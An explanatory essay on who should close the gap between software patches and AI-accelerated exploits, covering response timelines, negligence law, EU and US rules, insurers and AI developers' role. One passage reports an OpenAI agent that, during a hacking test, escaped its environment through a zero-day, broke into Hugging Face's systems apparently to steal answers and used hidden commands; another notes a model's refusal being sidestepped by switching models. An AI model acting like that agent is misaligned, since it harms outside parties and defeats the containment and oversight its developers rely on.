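Suppose a vendor announces a critical patch for a server that anyone on the internet can reach. If an attacker started at that moment and worked as fast as the one behind the PaperCut campaign, defenders would need temporary protection in place in less than four hours. Exploits for simple flaws may come sooner, so the sequence ends with a search for intruders even if everything went to plan.

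| By | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Does the server run an affected version? | Save the logs, make a backup and continue | Record the result and stop |
| 1 hour | Are there signs of a break-in? | Disconnect the server, leave it switched on and investigate | Continue |
| 1 hour | Can staff install the patch now and undo it if necessary? | Install it and go to the last question | Continue |
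| 2 hours | Can staff switch off the faulty function or restrict access? | Do it, check it from outside and prepare the patch | Continue |
| 3 hours | Is there a filtering rule for this flaw that is set to block? | Use it while preparing the patch | Take the server offline if the flaw gives outsiders control |
| 20 hours | Does the patch work on a test copy? | Install it | Keep the protection and contact the maker |
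| 24 hours | Is the newest patch running, and has a full search found no intruder? | Remove the temporary measures and watch the server for several days | Keep the measures, or disconnect the server if there are signs of an intruder |

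## Who is responsible for closing the gap

Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (2026), published two days after Google's report, cites experts who said that automatic updates help but much of the work falls on companies. A patch becomes public at once, but "it only protects you once you've installed it", Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026). The people whose data is at risk often can't install it, because the flaw is on somebody else's server.

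Whoever runs the server has to install the patch or block access to the flaw. But software makers determine how many patches there are and how hard they are to install, and AI developers have some influence over who can exploit the flaws. As of December 2026, EU law gives software makers 24 hours to report that attackers are using a flaw, but most private companies in the EU and the US have no fixed legal deadline for installing the patch.

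### What users can do and what only operators can do

A reader whose address is in the library program can update their own phone and browser, but only the library can add the missing check, because it is the *operator*, the organisation that runs the system.

In the week of the PHP flaws in October 2026, for example, Hunt (2026) offered advice to ordinary Windows users in *This week's PHP flaws are a preview of what's coming*. Such advice can protect their computers, but it can't repair the websites they visit, because PHP runs on web servers. PHP's developers said that updating it was "the only way to regain security" (quoted in Schneier, 2026).

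| Problem | What a user can do | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the user's own phone or browser | Turn on automatic updates and restart when asked | Nothing, since the patch comes from the maker |
| A flaw in a website's server | Nothing directly | Install the patch or block access |
| Stolen passwords | Use a passkey or a different password on every site | Store passwords only in scrambled form and reset them after a break-in |
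| Stolen personal details | Leave optional fields empty and close old accounts | Delete data it no longer needs and warn the people affected |

Private users are sometimes operators too. A household runs its own router, and a volunteer who looks after a club's website has to do the tasks in the last column.

### Why operators should bear the cost of delay

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. Once a working patch exists, that is usually the operator of the unpatched system.

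American courts have a related test for negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Someone is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L:

$$B < P \times L$$

The loss includes harm to other people, which a firm may leave out when it decides whether to patch quickly. *The patch tsunami is here, and it’s not someone else’s problem* (Selden, 2026) cites a survey by the insurer Hiscox in which 29% of organisations had suffered a successful attack in the past year. The average incident cost about $52,000 and caused 32 hours of downtime. Hiscox sells cyber insurance, so these figures serve only as an example.

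Suppose that installing a patch tonight would cost a firm $2,000 in overtime and lost business, and that waiting for next week's maintenance would add a 3% chance of a break-in. If a break-in would cost the firm $52,000, waiting costs it 0.03 × $52,000 = $1,560 on average, so a firm that counts only its own losses will wait. But if a break-in would also cost 5,000 customers $40 each, the total loss would be $252,000. Waiting would then cost the firm and its customers $7,560 on average, much more than the $2,000 needed to install the patch tonight. Fines and lawsuits can give the firm a reason to install it tonight by making the firm pay for its customers' losses as well.

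Selden wants company leaders to take responsibility, with boards reviewing patching performance. This makes sense because managers cause much of the delay. Weekly approval meetings are too slow, since Rapid7 research that Selden cites found that attacks on high-severity and critical flaws came an average of three days after disclosure in the third quarter of 2026, and that 71% of the attacks it tracked came within a week.

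### Small firms, volunteers and record patch counts

A village school or a volunteer-run website may have nobody who can install a patch on a Friday night, and the threat of a fine won't change that. For these operators, the cheapest precaution is usually to stop running their own server and pay a hosting company that installs patches for all its customers. The hosting company can then fairly bear most of the duty, if the contract also makes it responsible for plugins and other added programs.

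Larger firms complain with some justification about the number of patches. Microsoft fixed about 570 flaws in July 2026, 620 in August and 972 in September, according to Schneier, and Selden reports 1,413 for October and 1,093 for November. Firms don't have to install these fixes one by one on ordinary Windows computers, which receive each month's fixes in a single update. But an update with more changes is more likely to break something. If each fix had an independent one-in-10,000 chance of disrupting a particular firm, July's update would have had about a 6% chance of disrupting it and October's about 13%.

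A firm can also install every patch promptly and still suffer a break-in. Selden cites VulnCheck's count of 432 flaws with evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2025, of which 32.1% were exploited on or before the day of disclosure. Selden concludes that a firm can't win by patching faster and should first remove outside access to an exposed system. That goes too far, because faster patching could help with the other two-thirds of the flaws. But it is a good reason to judge operators on whether they limited access as well as on when they installed the patch.

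### What software makers owe their customers

Operators can also object that they didn't write the flawed code. If 10,000 firms each spend two hours installing a patch, the total is 20,000 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one person. The software's maker might have prevented the flaw with a few days of extra testing, but it has less reason to do that testing because its customers pay for the installation.

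AI may help makers remove flaws before attackers find them. Fry's *Patch window is officially dead as AI finds bugs faster than humans* describes Project Glasswing, in which Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and others use Anthropic's Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws. Schneier sees Microsoft's record numbers as an example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. He predicts that the numbers will keep rising as AI improves, then fall as the models run out of flaws to find, but says nobody knows when. Until then, makers that fix old flaws will add to operators' work in order to reduce it later.

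Makers can reduce that work by providing fixes for older versions. PHP's developers released their October fixes for four version lines on the same day, so operators did not have to move to a newer line, which might have broken their websites. Fixes that need no restart, like Microsoft's hotpatches, remove another reason to delay patching.

Many makers are volunteers, though. Nick Craig-Wood maintains rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the project received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one recent month. That is about 240 times the old rate. Roughly three-quarters of the reports contained something worth looking at. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the widely used download tool curl, was already spending "hours per day" on security reports in April, according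 to another post by Willison (2026).

The flood of reports also delays the CVE numbers that operators rely on. Craig-Wood said GitHub used to assign one in two or three days but now took three to four weeks, so he had to release fixes marked "CVE-PENDING". An operator whose tools look only for CVE numbers could miss such a patch for most of a month. It would be unreasonable to hold unpaid maintainers to a company's deadlines, but businesses that sell products built on their code could reasonably contribute staff or money to review the reports.

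### Releasing fixes without helping attackers

Madhavapeddy's experience with the web library led him to call for new release practices. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), he proposed developing fixes in private, releasing software continuously and using virtual patches like those of commercial content delivery networks, which relay traffic for many websites.

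Developing a fix in private keeps attackers from seeing it before users can install it, but the PHP case suggests that it can also leave users exposed for weeks. According to a timeline that Willison (2026) reproduces, the security firm Wiz found the first flaw on 19 August using AI models and reported its findings on 24 August. PHP's developers acknowledged the report 28 days later and released the patch 30 days after that, on the day the flaws became public. During those 58 days, an attacker with similar models could have found the same flaws while every PHP site remained unprotected. A faster reply would have shortened this period without revealing anything to attackers.

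With continuous release, the maker ships each fix almost as soon as it is in the public code. This would have helped greatly with the Firefox flaw in Anthropic's test, because the fix was public for 18 days before the release. Continuous release suits software that updates itself, but it can mean more tests and possibly longer delays for server staff who test every version.

#### Should makers withhold the details?

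Another idea is to release the patch but say less about it. The tests on kernel patches and sqlparse suggest that this can slow attackers a little, but it doesn't stop systems like exploit_agent that compare the code itself.

Defenders would lose more than attackers if makers withheld everything. Without the severity and the affected versions, they can't rank the patch, and without the name of the faulty function they can't switch it off. A sensible rule would treat each kind of detail separately:

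| Detail | Why defenders need it | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions, severity and whether outsiders can reach the flaw | To decide how urgent the patch is | With the patch |
| The faulty function and how to switch it off | To protect systems that have to wait | With the patch |
| Known attacks and the traces they leave | To look for intruders | As soon as the maker knows |
| An input or test that triggers the flaw | To write and check filtering rules | After a few days, but privately to filter makers at once |

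Naming the faulty function helps attackers too, but they can usually find it from the code. Withholding the test for three days would help only operators who install the patch in that time. With PaperCut, about half of operators did, so even a short delay can be worthwhile.

Some maintainers have considered closing their source code. *Does Mythos mean you need to shut down your Open Source repositories?* advises against it because AI companies and archives already have copies, and because many of a system's flaws are in components that other people wrote. Those copies contain only existing code, so closing a repository would still hide future fixes until their release, but a project can also do that by keeping only its security fixes private. Mythos Preview's results with Windows suggest that closed source gives little protection against strong models after the release.

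### What AI developers can do

AI developers can refuse to help attackers and can give defenders early access to their best models, but both measures have already run into problems. Willison reports that when Madhavapeddy asked Claude Fable to find the exploit for his own library, the model refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which found it. The refusal inconvenienced a maintainer, and an attacker could have gotten around it the same way.

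Limits on misuse work better where the flaw is hard to exploit. In ExploitGym, the model that anyone can download did far worse than Mythos Preview. As long as that difference lasts, attackers who can't use the strongest models will have more trouble exploiting browsers and operating systems. The limits do much less for web applications, where weaker models are often good enough, and they can't stop someone who runs a model on their own machine.

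This makes it more urgent to give defenders early access to AI models, because that access is most useful before attackers have similar ones. On 27 August 2026, more than 100 organisations signed OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The letter said AI labs should provide their best models to organisations such as hospitals and infrastructure providers, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). It also asked governments to help coordinate and fund cyber defence. But the letter set no timetable and promised no investment, as 吕 (2026) notes in *百余家科技巨头联名警告* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Many signatories, including CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and would benefit from the spending they recommend.

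The Next Web's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft want cyber defence treated as a leadership* reports that Anthropic has promised to give defenders what its strongest model finds while keeping the model itself. That reduces the risk of misuse but leaves Anthropic to choose which software to examine. Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, had no access to Glasswing and publicly asked for it. Large companies were among the first to get help, although small projects may need it more.

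Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues for open tools that defenders can inspect and run under their own control. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this view, but it also has relevant experience. In July an OpenAI agent broke into its systems during a test of hacking ability, apparently to steal the answers. According to Hugging Face's account, which Schneier quotes, the company used open models, including GLM-5.2, to decipher most of the agent's hidden commands. The agent had escaped OpenAI's test environment through a zero-day, so AI developers also have to contain their own tests. Schneier asks why the US authorities have not charged OpenAI under the federal computer crime law.

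### The EU's reporting duties for makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers products "with digital elements", from baby monitors and smartwatches to apps. Its first major duties for makers took effect as planned on 11 September 2026, as The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) confirms. When a maker learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

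The reports go through a single website to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that organisations that support open-source projects must also report, but only to the extent that they are involved in developing the product.

PaperCut's maker announced the attacks on its software 15 days before these duties began. Under them, it would have had to send an early warning by 28 August, four days before the mass campaign. But it had already warned its customers publicly, so the report would have changed little for them. The duty matters more when a maker would rather not disclose an attack, because the CRA also requires it to inform affected users. A maker does not have to report a patched flaw that nobody is known to be exploiting.

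Collecting reports on unpatched flaws in one place creates a target for attackers. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page says a national team may delay sharing a report with other countries in exceptional cases, if it has good security reasons.

The CRA's main duties, as adopted in 2024, apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must then sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Where possible, they must separate security fixes from new features and turn on automatic updates by default. Fines for the most serious failures can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A German press release from November, *Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) verschlanken / Mittelständische Unternehmen entlasten* (2026), calls for a slimmer law to relieve mid-sized firms.

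The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon give consumers another remedy. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Makers can be liable if their failure to supply a security update causes injury, property damage or the loss of personal data files. The directive's introductory text says they should not be liable when the owner fails to install an update the maker has supplied, which makes installation the owner's responsibility.

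### The EU's duties for operators

NIS2, an EU directive from 2022, applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. They must manage security risks, which includes handling vulnerabilities, and give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve and oversee the security measures, and EU countries must make it possible to hold those managers liable. The maximum fine for the most important organisations must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

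NIS2 itself sets no number of days for patching. A 2024 regulation requires cloud providers, managed service providers and certain other digital companies to install patches within a "reasonable time". They may skip a patch if its disadvantages outweigh its security benefits, but they must document their reasons. This exception is sensible for a patch that would break a system, but "reasonable time" gives an administrator little help in deciding whether to install a patch the night it is released.

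Countries had until October 2024 to turn NIS2 into national law. In July 2026 the Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to court for being late, and The Next Web reported at the end of August that only the Netherlands had since complied. Even if France had met the deadline, NIS2 would probably not have covered many of the French sites that exploit_agent's operator was targeting, because media companies are not a listed sector and each country decides whether to include schools.

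The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers some organisations that NIS2 doesn't. It requires organisations of any size that hold personal data to protect it with security appropriate to the risk. A small school with an unpatched server can therefore break the law even if NIS2 doesn't apply to it.

### American cases

No general US federal law sets a deadline for private companies to install patches, and CISA's new deadlines bind only civilian agencies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead takes action against companies whose security it considers unreasonable.

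The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its best-known patching case against the credit bureau Equifax. A patch for the web toolkit Apache Struts came out on 7 March 2017, and Equifax's security team ordered staff to install it within 48 hours. According to the FTC, nobody made sure that they did. Attackers used the flaw from mid-May and took data on about 147 million people. In 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with federal and state authorities. In 2022 the FTC warned that it would pursue companies that failed to take reasonable steps against a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging library.

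Equifax had more than two months to install its patch, so its case is of little help in judging a firm that attackers reach on day five. Such a firm may not be excused just because many others were equally slow. In 1932 Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, although most tugs had none. He reasoned that a whole trade could be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could apply the same reasoning to firms that don't use automatic updates.

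Software makers are harder to sue because their contracts usually limit what customers can recover. In May 2025, though, a judge in Georgia let Delta Air Lines proceed with most of its claims against CrowdStrike, including one for gross negligence, over CrowdStrike's faulty July 2024 update. If makers have to pay for faulty updates, they have good reason to test them, but perhaps also to release urgent patches more slowly.

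### Insurers' conditions

Insurers can set security requirements that the law does not. Application forms for cyber insurance commonly ask how quickly a firm installs critical patches, and a firm that answers falsely can lose its cover. In 2015 the insurer Columbia Casualty sued Cottage Health, a Californian hospital group, to recover a settlement of about $4.1 million. It argued that the hospitals had not maintained the security practices described in their application, which included checking for patches. A judge dismissed the suit without ruling on that argument, because the policy required the two sides to try alternative dispute resolution first.

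Chubb, a large insurer, has offered a clause for "neglected software" that gives customers 45 days to install a patch after the flaw's CVE entry appears. After that, the customer bears a growing share of any loss. This is more lenient than refusing to pay, but 45 days is very long by the standards of 2026. An organisation that took 43 days, Verizon's median, would meet the limit but would have patched more than five weeks after the PaperCut campaign began. If the CVE entry appears four weeks after the patch, the customer has about 73 days to install it.

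A shorter time limit for internet-facing systems would fit the evidence better, especially if blocking access counted as meeting it. Insurers could also lower premiums for customers who use automatic updates, which would reward small firms for a precaution they can manage.

### How the duties divide

| Duty | Who has it | Legal force on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report that attackers are exploiting a flaw | Maker | In force in the EU |
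| Supply security updates for years after the sale | Maker | EU duty from December 2027 |
| Pay consumers for harm from missing security updates | Maker | EU, for products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 |
| Install patches or otherwise control the risk | Operator | EU through NIS2 and the GDPR; US mostly case by case |
| Report a serious break-in | Operator | EU through NIS2 and the GDPR; US rules vary by state and sector |
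| Give defenders early access to strong models | AI developer | Voluntary |

A software maker, a hosting company, an outside IT contractor and an owner may all be involved with one server, and each may assume that another will install the patch. Before the next emergency, the owner should have a contract that states who installs patches for each program, how soon they must act, and who may take the server offline at night without asking anyone.
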